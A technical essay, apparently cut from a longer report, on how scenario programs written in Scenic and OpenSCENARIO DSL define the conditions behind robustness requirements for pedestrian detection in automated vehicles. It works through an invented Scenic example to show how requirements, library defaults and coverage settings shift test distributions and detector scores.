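# Probabilistic scenario programs as statements of environment and attacker assumptions in robustness requirements

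## What a robustness requirement for perception has to define

An automated vehicle needs perception software to turn the output of its cameras, radar and other sensors into an account of its surroundings, such as a parked van on the left and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which learn from example images and can fail when the road looks different from the examples. Engineers therefore write robustness requirements, which state that perception must keep working when it rains, when the sun is low, or when someone has tampered with a road sign. It is hard to define exactly which conditions such a requirement covers. A scenario program could define them. It is code that specifies a probability distribution over road layouts, road users, weather and behaviour, from which a computer can draw as many example situations as a tester wants. *Scenic*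 (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language of the same name for writing these programs.

### A vague requirement

A manufacturer might promise that its car, which has a single forward-facing camera, "detects pedestrians in rain". Two testers could reach opposite verdicts on this promise without misreading it. One tests at noon in a drizzle, with an adult in a light coat 20 metres ahead, and passes the system because it detects the adult in most frames. The other tests at dusk in a downpour, with a child 60 metres ahead, and fails the system the first time it misses the child. The promise doesn't specify what kind of rain, what distances or how often detection has to succeed. It also doesn't specify whether anyone is trying to make the detector fail, for instance by putting up a roadside poster with a pattern chosen to confuse it.

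Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, started from a goal that was hardly more exact, "Always[DetectPedestrian]", for a simulated emergency-braking system. They described the traffic in Scenic, ran it in the driving simulator CARLA and used a widely available detector, YOLOv5. With the weather held fixed, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In 50% fog it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late, though the team made only five runs for each type of pedestrian. The goal did not specify whether misses in fog counted against the system, so the researchers had to decide. They judged 50% fog plausible enough to count and extreme fog out of scope. That limit seems sensible, but they set it while sorting failures, and a manufacturer with a weak detector could set the limit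 to exclude conditions in which its detector fails.

Published requirements can be far more exact about performance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians. For objects that the radar predicts the car will hit within four seconds, the detector must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. A requirement has to state whether misses are counted per frame or per run, because the two limits are separate. For example, a detector that missed each pedestrian in 7% of frames, independently from frame to frame, would meet the 7% limit but miss two or more frames in about 4% of runs, when the five-frame rule allows only 1%.

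Under the SMIRK team's looser robustness clause, the detector must perform as required "in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD". "Ego" is the vehicle under test, and the ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions the automated system is designed for. The clause is therefore exactly as precise as the description of the ODD. The team could keep that description short because they chose ideal conditions: clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, rural single-lane roads, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Anyone who adds rain to the ODD has to define what counts as rain. The team also left out attackers, giving security a low priority because their safety standard does not cover it.

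*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that engineers write each requirement as a performance requirement plus an explicit set of operating contexts in which it must hold. In its example, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and the detector must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under every condition in a numbered row of a table. Each row sets the state of several factors, such as whether a lens scratch is absent, low or high. This is the right form for a requirement, but the table is coarse. It treats "malicious attacks" as a single factor that is either true or false, so a tester cannot work out from it what the attacker did.

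Regulators and rating bodies already define conditions one at a time. The US emergency-braking standard, published in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), defines ambient illumination as the light measured at the test surface, excluding any from the test vehicle, so that vehicle's headlights don't count. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, has made robustness a core element of its 2026 crash-avoidance assessment, as Palao, Schram and colleagues describe in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has headings for speed, initial position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but no separate heading for rain. One variation has the pedestrian moving at 8 km/h.

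### The basic terms

A scene is an arrangement of objects, agents and conditions at one moment. In standard usage, which *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) follows, a scenario is a development through a sequence of scenes. Scenic's designers use "scenario" to mean a distribution over scenes, which is one reason to call the code a "scenario program". A trace is the state-by-state record of one simulated or real run.

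The perturbation space is the set of changes in the scene under which the system must still work. For the invented camera, it might include heavier rain, a more distant or smaller pedestrian, and a poster on a bus shelter. A robustness requirement is a checkable statement that a system performs to a given level across a defined perturbation space. This space only partly overlaps with the ODD. The ODD is defined for the whole driving system and may include many conditions that a single requirement does not cover. It may also omit changes such as posters, because an engineer listing road types and weather may never think of them.

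These terms make it possible to distinguish a failure from an unfair test. Bennaceur and colleagues pass a failure on to the requirements engineers only when the trace violates the requirement and the conditions that produced it were admissible. A list of factors is not enough to decide admissibility, because factors combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) pairs an altered stop sign with sun glare, or with severe fog and low light, and reports that small changes in the height of the sun strongly affected perception. Separate requirements for weather and tampered signs would not cover either combination.

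### Four levels of scenario description

People describe driving scenarios at four levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined three of them (functional, logical and concrete) because different stages of development place incompatible demands on scenarios. Experts in a hazard meeting need ordinary language, whereas a test rig needs numbers. The abstract level was added between functional and logical in 2021. The table describes the pedestrian example at all four levels, with made-up values.

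| Level | What it contains | The pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | A pedestrian crosses ahead of the car in rain. |
| Abstract | Formal constraints on how things relate over time | At some moment a pedestrian is in the car's lane, ahead of it and in the camera's view. Rain falls throughout. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges, and optionally probabilities | Distance 10 to 50 m, walking speed 0.5 to 2 m/s, rain 1 to 10 mm per hour |
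| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Distance 32 m, walking speed 1.4 m/s, rain 4 mm per hour |

Somebody makes a decision at every step down the table. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's, which few people would dispute. "Rain" becomes a range whose upper end somebody has to choose, and the two testers would have disagreed about that choice.

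Menzel and colleagues treat probabilities as optional at the logical level, but a requirement that includes a percentage needs them. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in light rain and 70% in heavy rain. If 90% of scenes have light rain and the rest have heavy rain, it finds 96% overall. If only half have light rain, it finds about 85%. Whether the detector meets a 93% threshold depends on this mix, so a requirement that doesn't specify the mix has no definite meaning.

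The concrete level is also ambiguous. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the values that a tester fixes before a run from the full course of events that follows, which also depends on how the vehicle and everyone around it behave. A trace records the full course. Menzel and colleagues point out that even a complete set of starting values is not a test until someone adds the behaviour expected of the system.

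A scenario program can be written at more than one of these levels. In the journal version of *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a spectrum from a car at exact coordinates, through a car near those coordinates, to "a car on the road". The code can express every level except the functional one, and a reviewer will usually want the functional description alongside the program to show what the programmer meant.

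### Pixel changes and scene descriptions

Much of the research on robust neural networks defines the perturbation space in another way. It starts from a photograph x₀ and admits every image x that satisfies

‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left side measures how much the pixel values have changed, either as the largest single change (p = ∞) or as the square root of the summed squared changes (p = 2). The limit on this change is ε, which is usually small. The definition is exact and does not require a simulator. It developed from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small and often imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify them.

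An ε bound on pixel changes does not describe rain, because it lets every pixel change independently, whereas weather changes them together. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) makes the same objection for lighting and motion blur. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a study of how vision-language models score street images, the researchers had to revise their artificial rain after calibration. They rebuilt it from a combination of four physical effects that no single ε corresponds to: overcast light, a partly mirror-like wet road, scattering in the air and droplets on the lens.

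A bound on pixel changes handles occlusion even less well. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, and a black umbrella in front of a white coat changes some of them by nearly the full range. To allow the umbrella under the largest-change measure, ε has to be close to 255, and the bound then allows almost any image of the same size, including one with no pedestrian in it. A poster by the road raises the same problem. Summing the squares of the changes instead doesn't help much. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One differs from the original by 24.3 and looks nearly identical to it, while the other differs by only 23.2 but no longer contains the ball. A detector that gave the same answer for every image within that distance of the original would report a ball in the second version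 too.

Most of the images a camera could in principle produce are of no interest. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) put the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000, which has more than four million digits. They argue for prioritising changes that could arise in the application, such as a nearer or more distant vehicle, or a brighter picture.

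A scene description defines the perturbation space by what is in front of the camera rather than by changes to the image. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) formalises this. A point θ lists the features of the scene, such as positions, colours, lighting and weather. A process R, either a renderer or a real camera, turns θ into an image x = R(θ), and the network F turns the image into an output F(x). Engineers can then state the perturbation space as limits on θ, such as the maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour, the size of an umbrella, or the dimensions of a poster and its distance from the kerb. A reviewer who has never trained a network can read those limits and object to them.

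The two approaches are compatible. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) measures occlusion, rotation and brightness in their own parameters and recovers the ordinary pixel bound as a special case. Scene descriptions have drawbacks too. Two renderers can produce different images from the same θ, so a simulation result applies only to the renderer that produced it until someone checks it against real cameras. A description of the street also leaves out an intruder who alters the image data inside the car. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary pixel changes remain worth studying for security.

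### Where the idea comes from

The practice of writing down the environment is much older than Scenic and comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the three inputs a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier returns either yes, or no with an error trace that shows the violation. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M in the environment E satisfies the property P. Requirements engineers use a similar formula, in which assumptions about the domain and a specification of the machine must together guarantee what the stakeholders want. In both fields, a proof shows very little if it leaves out the assumptions about the environment.

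A chip or device driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface, and the modeller can allow more behaviour than will ever occur. Seshia and colleagues made environment modelling the first of their five challenges because this method fails for city traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows too much behaviour produces many spurious bug reports, such as collisions with pedestrians who suddenly appear under the bumper. A probability distribution helps because it can keep strange events possible while giving them little weight.

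In 2019, Fremont and colleagues proposed that a designer can model the environment as a program, which then becomes "a specification of the distribution of environments" in which the system should work correctly with high probability. They spent only a few sentences on the proposal. In their experiments, they used Scenic to generate training and test images for a network that detects cars, and they said they "could potentially" attempt proofs about a system combined with its program. In the 2020 version, they added the behaviour of agents over time and suggested that one very general program could describe a vehicle's whole operational design domain (ODD).

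*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) takes a related approach, letting a simulator define the inputs and aiming to prove safety properties for every case the simulator can generate. This is stricter than the wording Fremont and colleagues chose, "with high probability", which allows a detector to meet its requirement even if it fails in scenes that the program rarely generates. That allowance is reasonable for rain, because nobody chooses the weather, but an attacker can choose the scene and will look for the rare ones where the detector fails.

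The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether a scenario program can exactly define the conditions in a robustness requirement, including conditions that an attacker creates. The second is how a reviewer can tell that the program covers what matters. Running the program more times will not answer the second question, because if the program for the camera in rain places only adults on the road, no number of runs will reveal that the detector misses children.

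## Reading a scenario program and the distribution it defines

A reviewer who approves a scenario program as the definition of test conditions has to know how each line affects the possible scenes and their probabilities. The program below is an invented example for the camera that must detect a pedestrian ahead in rain. It uses Scenic 3 syntax, which builds on Python and shares its variables, functions and loops.

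```
 1  param map = localPath('town.xodr')
 2  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 3  behavior Approach():
 4      try:
 5          do FollowLaneBehavior()
 6      interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 8:
 7          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
 8  d = Range(10, 50)
 9  r = Range(0, 1)
10  param rain = r
11  ego = new Car with behavior Approach()
12  ped = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by d, facing Range(0, 360) deg, with regionContainedIn road
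13  require d <= 50 - 30*r
14  require[0.5] r > 0.5
15  terminate after 5 seconds
```

### The program line by line

Line 1 names a map file, which has to come first because the library in line 2 builds its road network from the map while loading. That library is a "world model", which defines roads, cars, pedestrians and some ready-made behaviours. It works with several simulators, and an engineer chooses one at run time by substituting a more specific model, such as the one for CARLA.

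Lines 3 to 7 define a behaviour, the routine an agent follows during a run. The car drives along its lane, and at every time step Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. If a pedestrian is within 8 metres, Scenic suspends the lane-following and applies the brakes for that step. Lane-following resumes once the condition is false. In this program the pedestrian has no behaviour and stands still, so the car stops and never resumes. A requirement on perception alone treats this simple driving behaviour as part of the test conditions, since it determines how fast the pedestrian gets larger in the image. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, similarly includes a program that draws the test car's target speed and braking force from ranges.

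Lines 8 and 9 draw a distance d between 10 and 50 metres and a rain intensity r between 0 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. Each is drawn once, so r has the same value wherever it appears. Line 10 stores r as a global parameter called `rain`. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, global parameters have no meaning within the language. Scenic copies their values into the scene, and any effect on the picture depends on the code that connects Scenic to the simulator.

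Line 11 creates the car. The name `ego` marks it as the reference point, and simulators usually render images from its viewpoint. The line gives no position, so the library's default places the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.

Line 12 places the pedestrian using three "specifiers", short phrases that each set some of an object's properties. The first, `ahead of ego by d`, leaves a gap of d metres between the front of the car and the pedestrian. The distance between their centres is about 2.6 metres longer, because it includes half the length of each. The other two specifiers override defaults that would spoil the test. An object placed ahead of another Scenic object takes that object's orientation unless the program gives a different one, so without `facing Range(0, 360) deg` every pedestrian would have their back to the camera. By default, the library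 also confines pedestrians to pavements and crossings, so without `with regionContainedIn road` the program would keep only scenes in which the spot d metres ahead was a crossing or, on a bend, pavement.

Line 13 is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy, and line 14 is a soft requirement, which a stated proportion of scenes must satisfy. Line 15 ends the run after five seconds.

### From code to probabilities

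Without the two `require` lines and the library's built-in rules, the program would be easy to interpret. Each run makes its random choices independently and produces one scene. A hard requirement adds a second step: discard every run that violates it, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to one. Let z stand for all the random choices in a run and p₀(z) for their probability density before any requirement applies. Let C(z) be 1 if the run satisfies every hard requirement and 0 otherwise. The program then defines the distribution

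p(z) = p₀(z) · C(z) / Z,

where Z is the proportion of draws that satisfy the requirements. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Adding `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1, which is what most readers would expect. A requirement that mentions two random quantities is harder to read, because it can change the distribution of both.

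### A distance limit that changes the weather

Line 13 looks like a sanity condition. It lowers the maximum distance from 50 metres when r is 0 to 20 metres when r is 1. An engineer might add it, reasoning that no camera can be expected to find a pedestrian 50 metres away in a downpour.

Assume a long, straight road, so that no other rule rejects anything, and ignore line 14 for now. At a given r, the permitted distances run from 10 to 50 − 30r metres, out of an original range 40 metres wide. The proportion of draws that Scenic accepts is

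(40 − 30r) / 40 = 1 − 0.75r.

The average of r is 0.5, so overall Scenic accepts 1 − 0.375 = 62.5% of draws. Now call rain heavy when r is above 0.5, which covers half of all draws. The draws that are both heavy and accepted amount to

∫ (1 − 0.75r) dr from 0.5 to 1 = 0.21875,

or 21.875% of the total. Dividing by 62.5% gives 35%. The requirement has cut heavy rain from 50% to 35% of scenes, even though line 9 still reads `Range(0, 1)` and line 13 appears to be about distance.

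Line 13 has a much larger effect on the hardest scenes, cutting the share that combine heavy rain with a pedestrian more than 30 metres away from 25% of all scenes to 1.7%. A detector that missed exactly those pedestrians and found all the others would score 75% without the line and 98.3% with it. The engineer may be right that the excluded scenes are unfair, but excluding them is a decision about what the camera has to do, so whoever approves the requirement should review it.

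The engineer could have limited the distance without changing the weather distribution by drawing r first, then writing `d = Range(10, 50 - 30*r)` and deleting line 13. The two versions have the same support, meaning they can produce the same set of scenes, but the probability of heavy rain stays at 50% in the second version. A reviewer who compared only the permitted ranges would miss this difference.

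On a real map, line 12 also skews the distribution. A point 50 metres straight ahead of a car on a bend is often off the road, and Scenic discards any scene that puts the pedestrian there because the pedestrian has to be on the road. Distant pedestrians are therefore rarer, and those that remain are mostly on straight roads. Writing `following roadDirection for d` instead of `ahead of ego by d` would measure the distance along the road and largely remove this effect.

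### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic draws from the distribution by rejection sampling. It makes all the random choices, checks the requirements and, if any fails, discards the draw and starts again. With line 13 alone, it needs 1.6 attempts per scene on average. This method samples exactly the distribution the formula defines, however complicated the requirements are, but it is slow when few draws meet them. A requirement such as `require d == 30` would never succeed, because a value drawn from a continuous range has essentially no chance of being exactly 30.

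By default, Scenic stops trying to generate a scene after 2,000 attempts. If only one attempt in 2,000 satisfies the requirements on average, more than a third of calls to the sampler will end without a scene. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

"Pruning", which removes impossible placements before sampling starts, also reduced the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some cases. If a car must lie entirely on the road and is 2 metres wide, its centre cannot be within a metre of the edge, so Scenic does not need to try positions there. Two other methods use the angle between objects and the width of a group of objects to rule out stretches of road. A fourth uses time limits, since a car that must enter a junction within 4 seconds and cannot exceed 15 metres per second has to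 start within 60 metres of it. Pruning leaves the distribution unchanged because it removes only positions that would have failed. None of these four methods helps with line 13, which compares two plain numbers, so Scenic still rejects 37.5% of draws.

A reviewer should ask for that rejection rate. A high rate shows that the requirements strongly shape the distribution, so the ranges in the text are a poor guide to it. The rate doesn't show whether a requirement is reasonable.

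### Soft requirements

Suppose a tester notices that heavy rain has dropped to 35% of scenes and adds line 14, `require[0.5] r > 0.5`, to bring it back to half. Heavy rain then appears in 67.5% of scenes.

Fremont and colleagues define a soft requirement as one that Scenic enforces with probability p and otherwise ignores. They state that the condition will then hold in at least a proportion p of scenes. Scenic's *Scene Generation* sets out the procedure that makes this true. The sampler first decides whether to enforce the soft requirement for the scene it is about to generate, and keeps to that decision however many draws it has to reject. If the condition would hold in a proportion q of scenes anyway, the final proportion is

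p + (1 − p) · q.

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.35, half the scenes have heavy rain because Scenic enforces it, and 35% of the other half have it by chance. To get 50% overall, the tester would have to write `require[0.23]`.

The sampler has to decide whether the requirement applies once, before it rejects any scenes. If it decided again after every rejection, it would keep fewer of the scenes where the requirement applied, and the proportion would be q / (1 − p + pq). For a condition that holds naturally in 10% of scenes, `require[0.9]` would then produce only 53%, well below the 90% minimum. Treating the decision as one more random choice in the formula for p(z) gives this wrong figure.

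The table compares four versions of the example on a straight road. The last row gives the score of the invented detector that misses only pedestrians more than 30 metres away in heavy rain.

| | Neither requirement | Line 13 only | Lines 13 and 14 | Distance range that depends on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with heavy rain | 50% | 35% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Average distance | 30 m | 24 m | 21.6 m | 22.5 m |
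| Heavy rain and over 30 m | 25% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Detector's score | 75% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 98.2% |

The third column has the most heavy rain, yet the detector scores nearly 97%. Line 14 brings back the rain but not the distant pedestrians that line 13 removed.

### Requirements that apply to a whole run

A Scenic program can also set requirements on how a run develops. `require always` means a condition must hold at every time step, and `require eventually` means it must hold at some point. If a run violates such a requirement, Scenic discards the whole simulation.

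A `require always` statement is useful for discarding runs that leave the intended situation, but dangerous in a test. Suppose an engineer writes `require always (distance from ego to ped) > 3` as a safety rule for the car. Scenic would treat it as a condition for keeping a run, and would discard every run in which the car came too close. A car that braked worse would have more of its failures removed from the record. Even a milder requirement of this kind can make the distribution depend on the system under test, so that two cars face different conditions from the same program. The pass criterion therefore has to be kept separate from the `require` statements.

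Scenic versions also differ in what happens after a rejected simulation. By default, the Scenic 2 simulator interface tried up to 100 simulations from the same starting scene. Scenic 3 tries one and then needs a new scene, on the grounds that repeated attempts from the same start may fail in the same way. Consider a starting scene in which half the runs are invalid. Under the Scenic 2 default, it almost always produced a valid run eventually, so it kept its full share of the test. Under the Scenic 3 default, its share is halved relative to a scene whose runs are always valid. The definition of the distribution therefore has to include the Scenic version number.

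### What imported code decides

The 15 lines contain no dimensions for the car or the pedestrian. Scenic's driving library makes cars 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and gives pedestrians a square footprint 0.75 metres across. The model for CARLA reduces the pedestrian's footprint to 0.5 metres. Car colours follow popularity statistics for real car colours. Pedestrians are turquoise, although simulators may not use that colour, according to the library's documentation.

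Some of these defaults could decide the outcome of a perception test. In the CARLA model, Scenic picks each pedestrian uniformly from a list of ready-made figures, so the proportion of children depends on a list that somebody compiled for another purpose. If two figures in a list of forty were children, a detector that missed every child could still find 95% of pedestrians. In the tests by Bennaceur and colleagues, the detector failed specifically on children. A reader cannot tell from the word `Pedestrian` in line 12 whether the test includes any children.

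The CARLA model has no `rain` parameter. It has a `weather` parameter, which Scenic by default sets at random from CARLA's weather presets. An engineer who switched to the CARLA model and changed nothing else would get images whose weather was unrelated to r, while line 13 still shortened the distances according to r. Someone has to write the code that turns r into a weather setting, and that code determines what "heavy" rain looks like. The documentation for an older version of Scenic's CARLA interface describes precipitation as a number from 0 to 100 that affects only the colour camera. It does not give a rate in millimetres per hour, so r = 0.5 does not yet specify a real rainfall rate.

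A program also inherits any objects and `require` statements from the Scenic files it imports. A limit like the one in line 13 could be in an imported file and change the weather in the same way without appearing in the main program.

A reviewer who has all the imported files also needs the command that started the run, because an engineer can use it to replace the world model or any global parameter without editing the program. For example, setting `rain` to 0 on the command line would override the value in line 10 but not the variable `r`, which line 13 uses. The simulated road would be dry, but the program would still remove distant pedestrians as if it were raining. If line 13 read `globalParameters.rain` instead, the command-line value would apply in both places.

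### What Scenic 3 added for perception

Earlier versions of Scenic described a flat world in which every object was a rectangle. This was adequate for placing cars on a road, but *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) explains that it caused two problems for perception. The first was that Scenic ruled out some realistic scenes because it treated overlapping rectangles as a collision. It could never put a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, for example. By the same rule, it could not have put a pedestrian under the roof of a bus shelter, where people are likely to stand in the rain.

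The second problem was that Scenic 2 ignored anything standing between the viewer and an object when it decided whether the object was visible. It checked only whether the corners of the object's rectangle lay within the viewer's field of view, so it would label a pedestrian hidden behind a van as visible. In a test, a detector that correctly reported no pedestrian would be marked wrong. In training, a network would learn to report pedestrians in images that showed only a van.

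Scenic 3 represents objects as three-dimensional shapes, which users can load from standard mesh files, and checks visibility by ray tracing. It sends out imaginary lines from the viewer and counts an object as visible if at least one of them reaches it without hitting something else first. Vin and colleagues used this to generate labelled images of a car approaching a junction from behind buildings. They wanted the difficult cases, in which the crossing car stays hidden until it is close, and selected them with one line:

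`require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`

The word `until` comes from linear temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. Scenic 3 accepts any formula in this notation, whereas Scenic 2 accepted only the `always` and `eventually` forms and needed extra code for anything more complicated. Scenic 2 would also have labelled the car as visible through the buildings, an error that earlier users had to correct by filtering the images by hand.

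The new check has limits that matter for a requirement. Scenic's *Visibility System* warns that the check can miss a visible object because it uses a finite number of rays. The default is five rays per degree, which puts them about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a narrow strip of a pedestrian beside a van could fall between two of them. The check can also err the other way, because a single ray reaching an elbow is enough for it to count the whole person as visible. It considers only distance, angle and solid objects, so rain does not affect the result.

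Visibility also depends on Scenic's defaults. The *Syntax Guide* lists a visible distance of 50 metres and a height of 1 metre for objects that do not specify their own. If a tester added `require ego can see ped` to the example, Scenic would measure the 50 metres from the centre of the car and silently discard pedestrians more than about 48 metres ahead of its bumper. The driving library's classes set a width and a length but no height, so an adult standing behind a parked car would be modelled as a box 1 metre high behind another of the same height. The adult would be labelled "hidden" even if the simulator's picture showed a head above the roof, so precise shapes help only if someone supplies ones that match those the simulator draws.

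Scenic 3 also dropped the default rule that every object must be visible from the ego vehicle, although the driving library turns the rule off anyway. A program can now produce scenes in which the pedestrian is completely hidden. The requirement determines whether those scenes belong in the test. A camera cannot detect a hidden pedestrian, but a requirement may be that the car promptly detect a pedestrian who steps into view, and a test of that has to start with the pedestrian hidden.

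### Where the definition is exact

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) argues that Scenic's formal semantics let a program precisely define a model of a system's environment. This is largely justified for single scenes. Fremont and colleagues define how specifiers combine, the order in which Scenic works out an object's properties, and how requirements change the probabilities. If two specifiers conflict, the program produces an error instead of picking one. Scenic also forbids `if` statements and loops that depend on random values, except in behaviours. The designers added this restriction to speed up sampling, but it also helps readers because the code takes the same path on every draw.

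The exception is an external parameter, whose value a separate search tool chooses and which therefore need not have a fixed distribution.

A program alone does not determine the distribution over whole runs, or traces, which also depends on the simulator and the vehicle under test. The program's formal output is a starting scene and a policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the agents' next actions. Fremont and colleagues specify the order in which requirements are checked and behaviours are run at each time step, but not where a car goes when it brakes. The simulator computes that physics, and they treat the simulator as an unknown function.

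Behaviours are also harder to read than the rest of a program, because they may branch on random values and make new draws as the simulation proceeds. In one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a car brakes when a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. The program draws the threshold once, at the start of the run, but draws the braking strength again at every time step. The reader can tell this only from whether each line is inside or outside the loop. If the threshold line were moved inside, the driver's threshold would change at every step, ten times a second with CARLA's default settings, instead of staying fixed for the run.

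A behaviour can also call ordinary Python code. It could load a neural network that steers the other cars, or read a file that later changes, and Scenic's formal semantics would constrain neither. In the example, the call to `FollowLaneBehavior` runs library code that computes the throttle and steering. The installed version of that code defines this part of the requirement, so a reviewer can determine the exact definition only by recording the version and reading the source.

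## Choosing a language for the scenarios

A Scenic program can define a distribution exactly, but only a reader who knows some Python and has all the imported files can check it. Anyone putting scenarios into a requirement has two other serious options. ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry, publishes OpenSCENARIO DSL, a programming language for driving scenarios. It defines which runs belong to a scenario, whereas Scenic defines how likely each scene is. The current version, 2.2.0, is dated 19 March 2026 (ASAM, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, publishes Flex 1889, a structured form of English that gives people who don't write code a common wording.

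### Scenarios written as constraints

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, an engineer writes conditions on a run, and a tool finds runs that satisfy them. This is the abstract level of scenario description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses overtaking as an example. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves into the lane on the left, and returns to the original lane to finish 5 to 10 metres ahead of the other car. The file does not determine when the car pulls out or how fast it goes.

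ASAM's *Semantics*, a chapter of version 2.0.0, defines the meaning of a file as the set of traces it accepts. Rejected traces fall outside the scenario and do not count as failed tests, since pass criteria apply only to accepted traces. The definition also applies to recordings, so an engineer can check whether a real drive belongs to the scenario. Neurohr and colleagues rate abstract scenarios as suitable for such monitoring and logical ones as unsuitable. The vehicle under test can also cause a trace to be rejected, so its failures may go uncounted because it drove badly, as can happen with `require always` in Scenic.

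An exact definition can still surprise its readers. In one of ASAM's examples, a car starts from a standstill, reaches 10 km/h, and then drives at 10 to 15 km/h. The file accepts the gentle acceleration most people would picture, but it also accepts a car that reverses or goes much faster than 10 km/h during the first phase, because the conditions on that phase apply only at its start and end.

The invented fragment below restates part of the pedestrian example, using d for the distance in metres and r for the rain intensity. It omits the lines that place the car and the pedestrian.

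```
1  scenario pedestrian_in_rain:
2      d: length
3      r: float
4      keep(d in [10m..50m])
5      keep(r in [0.0..1.0])
6      keep(d <= 50m - 30m * r)
7      cover(d, unit: m, range: [10..50], every: 10)
8      cover(r, range: [0..1], every: 0.25)
9      cover(d_and_r, items: [d, r], target: 5)
```

Each `keep` line is a constraint. Lines 4 to 6 permit the same pairs of distance and rain as the Scenic program with its distance limit. A reviewer needs to read more than this file, because the language lets an engineer change a scenario from another file.

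### What the `cover` directive counts

Lines 7 to 9 record which parts of the permitted set the tests have reached, but do not restrict the runs. ASAM's *Coverage*, a chapter of version 2.1.0, explains how this works.

A `cover` line starts with an item, the quantity to record. The tool records its value at a chosen event, by default the end of the scenario. That default is harmless for d and r, which stay fixed during a run, but it could make a count of the car's speed useless, because every car that stopped for the pedestrian would be recorded as travelling at 0 km/h.

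The `range` argument gives the values of interest, and `every` divides them into intervals called buckets. In the standard's example, a speed range of 10 to 130 km/h with a bucket size of 10 gives (130 − 10) / 10 = 12 buckets. ASAM describes the first as 10 to 19 km/h. This works for whole numbers, but it is unclear which bucket 19.5 belongs to. If the other buckets follow the same pattern, the last one ends at 129 and no bucket contains 130.

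The `items` argument in line 9 creates a cross, which counts combinations. Four buckets for distance and four for rain make 16 combinations. The `target` argument, here five, sets how many times the tests must reach a bucket before it counts as done.

Three of the 16 combinations are impossible. In the heaviest rain bucket, r is at least 0.75, so line 6 limits the distance to 27.5 metres and rules out both distance buckets beyond 30 metres. In the next rain bucket down, the limit is 35 metres, which rules out the distance bucket beyond 40 metres. The tests can therefore reach at most 13 of the 16 combinations, or 81%.

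An engineer could raise that ceiling with `ignore`, which excludes certain values from the count. An `ignore` expression for an item can refer only to that item and constants, so the one for distance cannot mention rain. Ignoring every distance above 40 metres would leave 12 combinations, of which the tests could reach 11, or 92%. The percentage would rise because the tests would no longer have to cover distant pedestrians, even in dry weather. An `override` in a project file can add an `ignore` to a library's coverage goal without changing the library, so a reviewer should search every file for both words before interpreting the percentage.

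Tools can also report different percentages for the same runs. ASAM's chapter describes a grade as the number of buckets reached divided by the total, so that seeing three of five possible values gives 60%, but it states that the calculation of the grade "is not part of the current specification". Suppose six of the 12 speed buckets have at least five runs, three have two runs each and three have none. With a target of five runs per bucket, a tool that counts any bucket with a run reports 75%, one that counts only buckets that meet the target reports 50%, and one that gives partial credit reports 60%.

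The grammar of version 2.2.0, in ASAM's *Language structure and syntax*, keeps `cover` but accepts any list of arguments after it, so it specifies neither the twelve buckets nor a grade. Tool vendors supply their own formulas. Foretellix's *Calculating the VGrade* describes an overall grade that the company's software recalculates when an engineer replaces the test plan, so the grade can change without new runs. A requirement that includes a coverage percentage should state the formula, whichever version of the standard it cites.

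### One file, several failure rates

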